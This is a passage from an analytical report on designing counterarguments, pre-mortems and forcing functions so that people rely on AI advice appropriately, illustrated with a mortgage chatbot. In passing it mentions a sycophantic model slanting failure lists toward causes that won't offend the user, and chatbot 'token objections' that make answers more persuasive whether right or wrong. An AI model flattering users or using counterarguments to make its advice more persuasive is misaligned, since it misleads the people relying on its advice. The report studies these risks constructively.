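The devil's advocate also helped less with the group of defendants for whom the prediction model was less reliable. The researchers had trained the model on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and its accuracy for them was only 48%, compared with 66% overall.

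The largest gain in accuracy comes from a study that combined devil's advocacy with other kinds of help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion without knowing which candidate was best. It could summarise what people had said, prompt quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly.

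All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the AI and 56.5% of groups with it. The result was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to each member privately or to the whole group. These results don't show how much the counterarguments contributed, because most participants who saw one also saw summaries, and summaries alone may help people combine scattered information.

Another problem is that Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with the AI were much more likely to reach unanimity. Some of them may have gone from a correct majority to a correct consensus, which would count as a gain in accuracy even though the majority's choice was the same. A fuller test would also compare how often groups unanimously chose a wrong candidate.

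Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, propose a devil's advocate for individual users. It would challenge an AI's explanations by pointing out rival interpretations and gaps in the AI's training data. They offer sample prompts but no experiment, and say the prompts still need testing.

### Objections that make an answer more persuasive

Advertisers and campaigners also raise objections to their own messages, but they do it to persuade. Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions arguments against its own position. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review, which combined 107 studies with 20,111 participants in total.

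In O'Keefe's analysis, the effect of raising an objection depended on whether the message refuted it. On topics other than advertising, messages that raised and refuted an objection were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection without refuting it were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis found the same order of persuasiveness.

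In advertising, by contrast, O'Keefe found no clear benefit from refuting the objection, though few studies had tested it. Martin Eisend later found, in a meta-analysis of two-sided advertising, that admitting a weakness made the advertiser more credible.

Neither form is likely to have a large or dependable effect. In *Message Design Choices Don’t Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), O’Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders face, including whether to mention opposing arguments. The effects were small on average and varied too much to rely on in a particular case.

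Many counterargument sections written by chatbots follow the refuted pattern, in which the chatbot mentions an objection, explains why it is not serious, and repeats the recommendation. If the persuasion research carries over, such a section will make readers slightly more likely to accept the answer, whether it is right or wrong. A company that added counterarguments as a safeguard could then increase overreliance. This is an inference, because the persuasion studies measured changes in people's attitudes, not whether they could tell right advice from wrong.

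The counter-explanations in *Adjust for Trust* fit the inference reasonably well. There too, the AI kept its recommendation, but the explanations left the objection unanswered, and people with high trust accepted wrong advice less often. Leaving every objection unanswered isn't a solution either, because it may also make right answers less convincing. A counterargument helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they find it more convincing when the answer is wrong.

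### A token objection and a decisive one

Suppose the bank's chatbot recommends the 5.5% fixed rate over the 5% variable rate on a $300,000 mortgage, and ends with this paragraph:

> Some borrowers prefer a variable rate because rates may fall. But nobody can predict rates, and a fixed payment gives you certainty. The fixed rate remains the better choice.

This is a token objection. It is true, but it applies equally to every buyer, and the next sentence dismisses it. It gives the buyer nothing to check and no reason to decide differently.

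A decisive objection names a fact that would reverse the recommendation:

> If you are likely to sell within two years, the variable rate is the better choice, because leaving the fixed rate early would cost you about $9,000.

This objection is decisive because $9,000 over two years is $4,500 a year, or 1.5% of the loan. That raises the effective cost of the fixed rate to about 7% a year, ignoring repayments of the loan itself. For a buyer who sells after two years, the fixed rate would be cheaper only if the variable rate averaged more than 7%, two points above where it starts.

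Suppose 200 of 1,000 buyers will move within two years, so the fixed rate is wrong for them and right for the other 800. Without a counterargument, 90% of both groups accept it. The token objection makes the answer slightly more persuasive, raising acceptance to 93% in both groups. The decisive objection lowers acceptance to 45% among buyers who will move. It also lowers acceptance to 88% among those who will stay, because a few of them worry needlessly.

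| | Right advice accepted (of 800) | Wrong advice accepted (of 200) | Appropriate responses | Average loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterargument | 720 | 180 | 74% | $1,740 |
| Token objection | 744 | 186 | 75.8% | $1,758 |
| Decisive objection | 704 | 90 | 81.4% | $954 |

The losses assume, as before, $9,000 for accepting wrong advice and $1,500 for rejecting right advice. The token objection slightly raises the share of appropriate responses, but discrimination stays at 0 and the average buyer loses $18 more than with no counterargument. The decisive objection saves the average buyer $786, even though 16 more people turn down a loan that would have suited them.

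To encourage decisive objections, the bank could instruct the chatbot to name a fact about the buyer that would change the recommendation and say what the buyer should do if that fact is true, rather than asking for "a counterargument". The instructions should also let the chatbot leave the section out when it can't name such a fact.

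## What pre-mortems do when people run them

A pre-mortem can uncover the same kind of fact that a decisive objection does. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the exercise for project teams, so most of the evidence concerns people who listed their own reasons a project might fail, rather than people who read a model's list.

### Klein's procedure

Suppose the bank plans to launch its mortgage chatbot in eight weeks, with two weeks to write the instructions, four to test them and two to train staff. Under the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the team would do the following.

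1. The project manager briefs everyone on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. It is next year, and the bank has switched the chatbot off.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons that would normally be impolitic. A mortgage adviser writes that the chatbot quoted old exit charges because nobody had the job of updating them. A trainer writes that the director chose the launch date before anyone had estimated the work.
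4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the list is complete.
5. After the session, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan, such as making one adviser responsible for the charges.

In a pre-mortem, the leader asks people to imagine that the plan has already failed and to explain what went wrong, rather than asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary risk meeting. Psychologists call imagining that a future event has already happened "prospective hindsight".

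### Where the 30% claim comes from

Klein supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Many guides repeat the 30% figure, sometimes with changes. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) leaves out the word "correctly". EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by contractors to the US Department of Energy, gives it as "up to 30%" and applies it to project risks.

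The original result, from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, seems to have been narrower. Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers appear to have counted the reasons without assessing their quality. If so, their study does not show that people identified reasons "correctly".

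A team that lists 30% more reasons in a pre-mortem may or may not have found more real weaknesses. Suppose it lists 10 reasons in an ordinary meeting, four of which describe real weaknesses, and 13 in a pre-mortem. If the three extra reasons are also real, the team has found seven weaknesses instead of four. If all three are imaginary, it has found nothing new, and the share of its reasons that are real has fallen from 40% to 31%.

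The number and quality of ideas can move in opposite directions. In an experiment on spotting fraud, *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* (Carpenter, 2007) found that auditors who brainstormed in teams produced fewer ideas overall than auditors working alone, but more good ones.

### Pre-mortems lower confidence

The best-known direct test measured confidence. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. One group ran a pre-mortem, three others listed pros and cons, listed only cons or wrote a general critique, and a fifth served as a control. Collins reports that the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

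A smaller follow-up by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, used a university's plan to give everyone five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. The 53 students imagined that the plan had failed completely, imagined that it had succeeded completely, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, and the effect was large (d = 0.81, measured in standard deviations). Veinott worked on both studies and the method's inventor worked on the earlier one, so tests by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

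Lower confidence after a pre-mortem is an improvement only if the team was overconfident, as people often are about plans. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers a team's confidence in a plan from 85% to 65%. If the plan has a 60% chance of success, the new estimate is nearly right. If the plan has a 90% chance, the team is now far too pessimistic and may cancel a good project.

Each of these experiments used only one plan, so the results could reflect either better judgement or a higher threshold for accepting any plan. The recovery after the students proposed solutions is just as hard to interpret, because nobody tested the solutions.

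### Better ideas, and sometimes better plans

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that measured the quality of people's ideas. *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) compared pre-mortems with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. Collins describes the method in detail.

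Experts who did not know which technique a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change for creativity and usefulness. A score above 70 on both scales counted as "quality". The pre-mortem teams found more quality risks and proposed more effective changes.

The teams also found more of the "black swans", rare and potentially disastrous events that the planners of a real project had missed. This is closer to a test of correctness than the 1989 count, because the researchers could compare the risks the teams listed with a historical case. In the terms of the bank's audit, it measures recall on a few important risks, but not how many false alarms the teams raised.

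The experiment's 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so only about ten teams used each technique. The pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, according to Gallop's dissertation, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*.

Pre-mortems seem to help auditors too. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) reviews an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Pre-mortems produced more and better ideas about possible frauds than brainstorming did.

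Records from real projects are encouraging but harder to interpret. EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems at Savannah River, an American nuclear site. The sessions took about three hours and identified 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that later appeared in the projects' official registers, 74% came from the pre-mortems and the rest from a standard review. But the pre-mortem always came first, so it could identify the obvious risks before the review began. The two methods found similar proportions of serious and minor risks. The study had no comparison group, and EFCOG did not count how many of the risks came true.

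People may find a good reason why a plan could fail and still not change it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams during a year-long project to make a video game. On average, a team thought of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no control group, so teams without a pre-mortem might have cut even less.

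The psychologist Daniel Kahneman expected something like this. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes Kahneman's guess that a pre-mortem generally won't make people abandon a plan they are about to adopt, but that they will probably improve it in small ways. Small improvements are enough if the plan is basically sound, but a mortgage buyer who has received wrong advice may need to reverse the decision. Even then, a small change such as negotiating a lower exit charge might help.

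Few studies of pre-mortems measure outcomes. In one field test, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, using a short pre-mortem for half and the standard military method for the rest. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation (roughly, getting stuck on one idea), without taking longer to plan or carry out the exercises. This is the best sign that the method can improve what people do as well as what they write down. But the cadets had made the plans themselves and could act on their lists at once, unlike someone reading a chatbot's advice.

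### More blame on outside causes

Pre-mortems can also make people too lenient with themselves. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoff or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve.

People in the pre-mortem group imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

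The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good result. But people who imagined failure blamed it more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act.

Some of this blame was probably fair, since people who predict a basketball game don't control the result. Lack of control is a weaker excuse for missing a health goal. The participants were also explaining their own failures, whereas in Klein's procedure a colleague can point out a fault that the person responsible would rather not mention.

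The mortgage buyer's own pre-mortem may contain too many outside causes, such as "rates fell," relative to problems the buyer can still fix, such as "I never asked what it would cost to leave." A model's list might be more balanced because it isn't shaped by pride in the buyer's choices, but a sycophantic model's list might favor causes that won't offend the buyer, such as the bank or the economy. *Problems with Premortems* tested only lists that people wrote themselves.

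### Which parts of the exercise matter

A pre-mortem combines several changes to an ordinary meeting, and the experiments separate them only partly.

Assuming that failure is certain seems to have an effect beyond that of looking for weaknesses. In the flu experiment, confidence fell about half as much among students who listed only cons as among those who ran a pre-mortem. Comparisons with a technique that asks for the worst-case scenario gave mixed results. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons among 72 people working alone, but the pre-mortem produced more in a study of 82 people working alone or in groups.

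A pre-mortem's effect depends on imagining failure as well as on treating the outcome as certain. In Keysor and colleagues' experiment, only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group in confidence; those who imagined certain success did not.

A pre-mortem looks only for problems with the proposed plan and not with the alternatives, which may be worse. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course that Klein teaches, includes a "Double-Barreled" version that weighs the risks of a plan against those of inaction. If a buyer reads how the fixed rate went wrong but not how the variable rate went wrong, the exercise will favour whichever loan the chatbot did not recommend.

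Having people write alone before anyone speaks is meant to stop the most talkative from steering everyone else. EFCOG recommends up to 20 minutes of silence for this reason. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *A Field Experiment Comparing the Outcomes of Three Fraud Brainstorming Procedures* (2010), which studied 2,614 auditors, appeared to support it, but the journal later retracted the paper. Keysor and colleagues' second experiment found that individual and group pre-mortems had similar effects on confidence, but its sample of 43 students is too small to show that they work equally well.

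The exercise also makes it easier for people to disagree. McDermott (2023) recalls Klein showing a class the day's agenda and asking for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in it. In a pre-mortem, the leader announces that the project has failed, which makes criticism part of the task. According to the blog Farnam Street, Klein has said that members may even compete to raise obstacles that others have missed.

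In one of Klein's own cases, this permission brought out both a problem and its solution. A team was preparing software for military planners. During the pre-mortem, someone who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster method but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and Klein says the project was highly successful.

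### What is left when a model writes the list

A model can easily write as if a plan has failed. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes turning the pre-mortem question into a prompt that asks a model why it might be wrong. But in the experiments with people, the participants imagined the failure themselves. Reading a model's sentence, such as "It is 2030 and you regret fixing", may have a weaker effect than coming up with it yourself.

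When a model writes the pre-mortem, the benefit of giving people permission to dissent mostly disappears. The model can criticise the director's launch date without fear, but it can't reveal a faster method that the developers have kept to themselves. According to You On AI's *The Pre-Mortem Technique*, Klein sees value in combining AI-written lists with team discussion, provided that the lists do not replace the discussion. A buyer using a chatbot alone has no discussion for the list to replace, and a couple might start one if the list gives one of them a reason to mention a job offer in another city.

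Independent writing is also difficult to preserve when a model contributes. Ten people writing separately draw on different experiences, but a model's ten reasons may all reflect one view of the plan. If the team reads the model's list before writing its own, no one's list is independent of the model's.

The model could instead use the exercise to improve its plan before showing it to anyone. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that makes a model check for possible failures before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's plans contained 1.48 fewer failures on average with this prompt. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 per plan from 0.55, though this result was barely statistically significant. The user benefits from such a check without reading a list. *PreFlect* (2026) describes a similar check that tells the model to flag at most two critical errors and ignore minor ones. Since few buyers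 will work through 32 risks, a list for human readers might benefit from the same limit.

Any such list is useful only if the model can name reasons that matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They had models forecast the same event several times and looked for "cruxes", factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to name the cruxes in advance, using several prompts, including a pre-mortem.

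The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each source, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups that contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Then they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" to see how many mixed groups would arise by chance.

| Forecasts | Groups with both kinds of crux | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 59 college basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
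| 15 events from a public forecasting site | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The models' predictions did worse than chance because the models tended to raise different subjects from the ones that divided the forecasts. For one game, a model asked whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts had disagreed about facts such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third.

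Cruxes taken from a single finished forecast came much closer to chance on the basketball games, at 18.8% compared with 25.1%. This suggests that the bank should request a pre-mortem after the chatbot has worked through the buyer's case, preferably several times. However, most of the models were small, and a model does not necessarily get a question wrong when its forecasts disagree. Reber and colleagues also say that finding out whether the cruxes help anyone make a better forecast would require a human study.

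No published experiment appears to compare people's decisions with and without an AI-written pre-mortem. The closest is probably *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI wrote the plan but people questioned it. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and the plans for three of the tasks contained a deliberate error.

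Before giving a final verdict, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, much like a small pre-mortem. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises had no clear advantage and may have been worse. Yet participants found the what-if exercise more helpful. Apart from a short warm-up, only one task had an error-free plan, so the experiment provides much less evidence about whether either exercise makes people reject good plans.

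## Whether the model or the user should write the failure analysis

A chatbot can write ten reasons against its own advice in seconds, while someone choosing a mortgage may need several minutes to think of one, and may give up. But that person may know something the chatbot doesn't, such as a job offer in another city, and may take a reason more seriously after working it out alone. Psychologists were studying the effects of writing such reasons decades before chatbots existed, though mostly with quiz questions rather than real decisions.

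### Writing reasons against your own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way and stated how likely they were to be right. For another ten, the volunteers first filled in a grid with every reason they could find for and against each answer.

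On the ordinary questions, people's average confidence was 72.0%, but they were right only 62.9% of the time. With the grid, confidence fell to 69.7% and accuracy rose to 66.9%, so overconfidence shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. The fall in overconfidence was statistically significant, but the rise in accuracy was not.

The grid took about three minutes per question. In a second experiment, Koriat and colleagues tried a shorter task, asking 200 people to choose an answer, write one or two reasons, and then state their confidence. The table compares each group's results before and after it started writing reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

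| Reason written | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting the answer | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Supporting reasons made almost no difference, probably because people think of those anyway. Calibration error fell by 0.006 both among people who wrote a contradicting reason and among people who wrote one of each. The first drop was the only significant improvement, but because the two drops were the same size, there is little evidence that a contradicting reason works better alone.

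People also found it hard to produce contradicting reasons. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group from the main analysis because those 11 had written only or mostly supporting reasons. When people wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason, the contradicting reason often only qualified the supporting one, much like the token objections that chatbots write.

The short exercise had little effect on people's confidence or their answers. In the contradicting group, average confidence fell from 71.3% to 70.4% and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.3%, but neither change was significant. Even a larger fall in confidence would help someone considering a fixed-rate mortgage only if it led them to check something or choose differently.

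A specific task seems to work better than a general appeal to be careful. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both experiments, leading people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The instruction to be fair resembles a generic disclaimer, since it encourages care without giving people anything specific to look for.

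The technique can also work when someone else supplies the starting point, which is closer to a chatbot user's position. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

### Reading someone else's reasons

Koriat and colleagues didn't give another group the same reasons to read, so their experiments can't show whether the benefit came from the reasons or from the effort of finding them. In the 1984 experiments, some participants received an explicit instruction to consider the opposite, while others received materials that made the opposite possibilities more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias, which suggests that well-chosen text can provide some of the benefit.

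However, people may argue with a reason they didn't come up with themselves. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. A buyer who already wants the fixed rate may therefore read the chatbot's objection mainly to find fault with it. The buyer could also dismiss an objection they wrote themselves, but only by rejecting their own reasoning.

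Resistance to a caveat can be useful. If this bank has no exit charge, a buyer who questions a caveat about one will avoid a mistake. Resistance is harmful when people scrutinise only the caveats they dislike and accept weak reasons for what they already wanted to do.

### Why asking for ten reasons can backfire

If one contradicting reason helps a little, a designer might ask users for ten. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested how the number of reasons affects hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as having been predictable. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently.

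People found it hard to list ten alternatives, and their hindsight bias increased. They seem to have concluded from the difficulty that there couldn't be many. People who listed only two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias.

A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people to list four or twelve alternatives for a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve again increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed.

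These experiments concern past events, so they apply only indirectly to decisions about the future. Still, a buyer who must list ten ways the mortgage could go wrong might get stuck after three and decide the loan is safe. Asking for two would avoid most of the danger of this mistake.

A model can spare the buyer the effort of listing what could go wrong. But because reading a long list is easy, the buyer may conclude that a sound plan has many weaknesses. The length of the list is weak evidence about the plan, since the model could write ten items for any mortgage.

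### Listing what you don't know

People can list the information they lack instead of arguing against an answer. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Managers Can Curb Overconfidence* gives the example of judging whether a Subway meatball sandwich has more calories than a McDonald's Quarter Pounder with cheese. Someone might realise that they don't know how many meatballs are in the sandwich or how big they are.

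In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) compared this technique with arguing for another answer. They gave 254 people eight questions with four options each. One group listed two missing facts that would help them answer, another wrote two reasons for an option they had rejected, and a third wrote nothing.

| Exercise | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence (points) |
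|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Two reasons for a rejected option | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Two missing facts | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |

Listing missing facts significantly reduced confidence. Arguing for a rejected option left confidence unchanged but significantly increased the share of right answers, perhaps because some people realised that another option was better and switched. The second result is more valuable for this report, which judges failure analyses by what people decide. But in the next experiment, neither exercise improved accuracy.

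That experiment, with 250 people, tested whether the exercises reduce confidence only where it is too high. On topics where people were usually overconfident, such as calories, listing missing facts cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On topics where people were well calibrated or underconfident, it had no significant effect. This suggests better judgement rather than general caution, though the difference between the two kinds of topic fell just short of significance (p = 0.063).

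According to the INSEAD article, arguing for the alternative is a "blunt instrument" that can make people lose confidence unnecessarily. The paper's evidence for this is weak, since the exercise had no significant effect on overconfidence in either kind of topic.

People need to know enough about a subject to notice what is missing. Walters and colleagues distinguish gaps that people can recognise when prompted from gaps they could recognise only after learning more about the subject. An intelligence analyst considering whether a country has nuclear weapons may realise that they don't know whether it has enriched uranium, but someone who has never heard of enriched uranium can't list it as an unknown.

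A first-time buyer who doesn't know that exit charges exist is in the same position, but the chatbot can easily supply that item.

### Forcing functions

People rarely do any of these exercises without a prompt. A forcing function makes users think for themselves before they can accept an AI output. In the best-known test, from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked people to make meals healthier with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide alone before they saw the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked.

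Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that when the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong, people made better decisions with forcing functions than with explanations, though they disliked the forcing functions. The people who benefited most already tended to reason carefully, so forcing functions may be least helpful to those who need them most.

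The steps in that experiment gave people time or a reason to form their own view, but didn't tell them what might be wrong. Such steps are useful only to someone who can form a good view. A buyer who doesn't know how mortgages work could wait 30 seconds and learn nothing.

An expert quoted in the same article expects doctors and lawyers to accept such friction more willingly than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. If the bank's customers react this way, a forcing function on every answer could drive them to a chatbot without one.

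### The experiment with AI plans

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions that show people where to look. Their 214 participants reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks. The plan for analysing product reviews contained an incorrect step, the plan for tidying up council minutes lacked a necessary step, and the plan for summarising a news article included irrelevant steps. The other two plans were sound.

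For each task, people rated how ready the AI's work was, did their exercise, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether people had identified the error in their feedback, or correctly reported that there was none.

The assumptions group worked out what the AI had taken for granted in a step of the plan, and could write their own answers or choose from options. The what-if group imagined the most important step failing or changing. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

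The what-if group had the highest rate of overreliance and the assumptions group the lowest. The difference was significant, and its effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) implies a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points if people missed between 20% and 80% of the errors. No other difference in overreliance was significant, so the experiment shows that the assumptions exercise works better than the what-if exercise but only suggests that it works better than no exercise.

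The assumptions group also had the lowest rate of underreliance, so there is no sign that its members simply rejected more plans. But the differences in underreliance were not significant, and the study measured it on only two sound plans.

The paper's appendix gives estimates, labelled as accuracy rates, that adjust for differences between people and tasks. They contradict the main results in two ways. The groups rank in the opposite order, with the assumptions group lowest, and people appear more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model predicted mistakes rather than correct judgements. If so, the estimates are as follows.

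| Exercise | People | Plans misjudged (adjusted estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 52% |
| Assumptions | 45 | 33% |
| What-if | 50 | 58% |
| Both | 59 | 42% |

These figures combine overreliance and underreliance. They would make the assumptions exercise look very useful, but the appendix is inconsistent about whether the group that did it differed from the group with no exercise. One comparison gives a p-value of 0.002 and another gives 0.33.

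The group sizes are another reason for doubt. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started nearly equal in size. Since 60 people finished without an exercise and only 45 finished with the assumptions exercise, more people probably dropped out of the assumptions group. Those who stayed may have been more patient than average.

People's opinions of the exercises didn't match the results. Their ratings of the what-if and assumptions exercises didn't differ significantly, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the what-if exercise as the one participants found more helpful. People rated doing both exercises significantly higher than doing either one. Of the 12 people who tried the exercises in separate interviews, six preferred the assumptions exercise overall and four preferred the what-if exercise.

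One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. When asked for an assumption, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that it seemed to rely on information missing from the source document. Another said the what-if exercise was "more mental work than I expected". Finding an assumption may be easier because it is already implicit in the plan, while a what-if question requires people to imagine a failure and trace its consequences.

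Participants in every group had to do the thinking themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether reading a finished failure analysis helps. In the assumptions exercise, however, GPT-4o had written the options, which were an assumption behind the step and a decoy. The what-if questions came from a fixed template and contained no such hints. Some of the advantage of the assumptions exercise may therefore have come from model-written text that users had to think about before they could continue.

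### Feedback on the user's own reasoning

A model can also comment on an analysis the user has written. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, asked 21 people to build an investment portfolio from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform, for a cautious 40-year-old who planned to invest for about ten years. Each participant used two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other asked participants to write down what they intended to buy or sell and why. It then inserted comments in bold into their text.

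The comments fit better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. With 21 people and a task with no single right answer, the difference in outcomes is only weak evidence that commenting works better.

In the mortgage example, the buyer might write, "I want the fixed rate because our budget is tight and we'll be here for years, unless I take the job in Leeds." The chatbot could then comment on exit charges next to the part about the job. If the buyer had asked only which rate to take, the chatbot would have had no reason to mention Leeds.

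Reicherts and colleagues also describe an earlier aviation study in which an AI either recommended an airport or supported pilots continuously as they reasoned, for example by highlighting constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted the continuous support more readily, and it caused less overreliance. They decided faster when the AI combined this support with recommendations.

The model can also put its comments beside its own suggestions. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called "provocations", in which an AI suggests factors for ranking the entries in a dataset and shows a short critique with each factor. Users don't have to write anything first, so this design takes less effort than writing a rationale, but they can also skip the critiques more easily.

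### When checking is worth the effort

The user still has to decide whether to check the advice, whoever writes the analysis. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze alone, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake.

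A simple version of this account is that a user checks when

e · f · L > C

where e is the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, f is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss it would prevent and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose a buyer thinks the chatbot has a 2% chance of being wrong and expects a check to find half of all errors. With $9,000 at stake, checking seems to be worth $90. If the check takes two hours of reading bank documents, and the buyer values that time at $100, the buyer will skip it. But if the advice is actually wrong for one buyer in five, the check is worth $900, and skipping it is a mistake.

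A specific caveat can change the buyer's decision by making the answer quicker to check. The caveat "Ask the bank what it charges for leaving early" lets the buyer replace two hours of reading with a ten-minute call, which takes about $8 worth of their time. The call is worthwhile even for a buyer who thinks the chatbot is almost always right. A generic disclaimer can only raise the buyer's estimate of the chance of error, and checking still takes just as long.

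Model-written text can also discourage checking. If a list of risks makes the chatbot look thorough, the buyer may think an error is less likely and skip the call. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, where people who saw explanations opened fewer evidence documents.

The account also fits a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Someone who trusts the AI expects few errors, and someone who trusts their own ability expects to find them. But the survey can't show whether confidence affects critical thinking or the other way around.

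Forcing functions require users to put in some of the effort whether or not they think it is worthwhile. This helps when people underestimate the risk, as the buyer does here, but wastes their time when they have judged it correctly.

### Choosing who writes

The best choice depends on how much a mistake would cost, how much the user knows and how much time there is.

| Situation | Who should write |
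|---|---|
| A mistake would cost little | The model, and only if it has a specific caveat |
| A mistake would cost a lot, but there is little time | The model, which should name the most important thing to check |
| A mistake would cost a lot, and the user knows the subject | The user first, then the model comments |
| A mistake would cost a lot, and the user is new to the subject | The model lists the facts that matter, and the user supplies the answers |

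Someone choosing a soup recipe shouldn't have to write anything. A bank's mortgage adviser, who will notice most gaps when prompted, could write two reasons against a recommendation before reading the model's reasons. The adviser's list would then be independent of the model's, and the model could still add a fee the adviser had forgotten.

The first-time buyer needs more help, and could use a mixed version:

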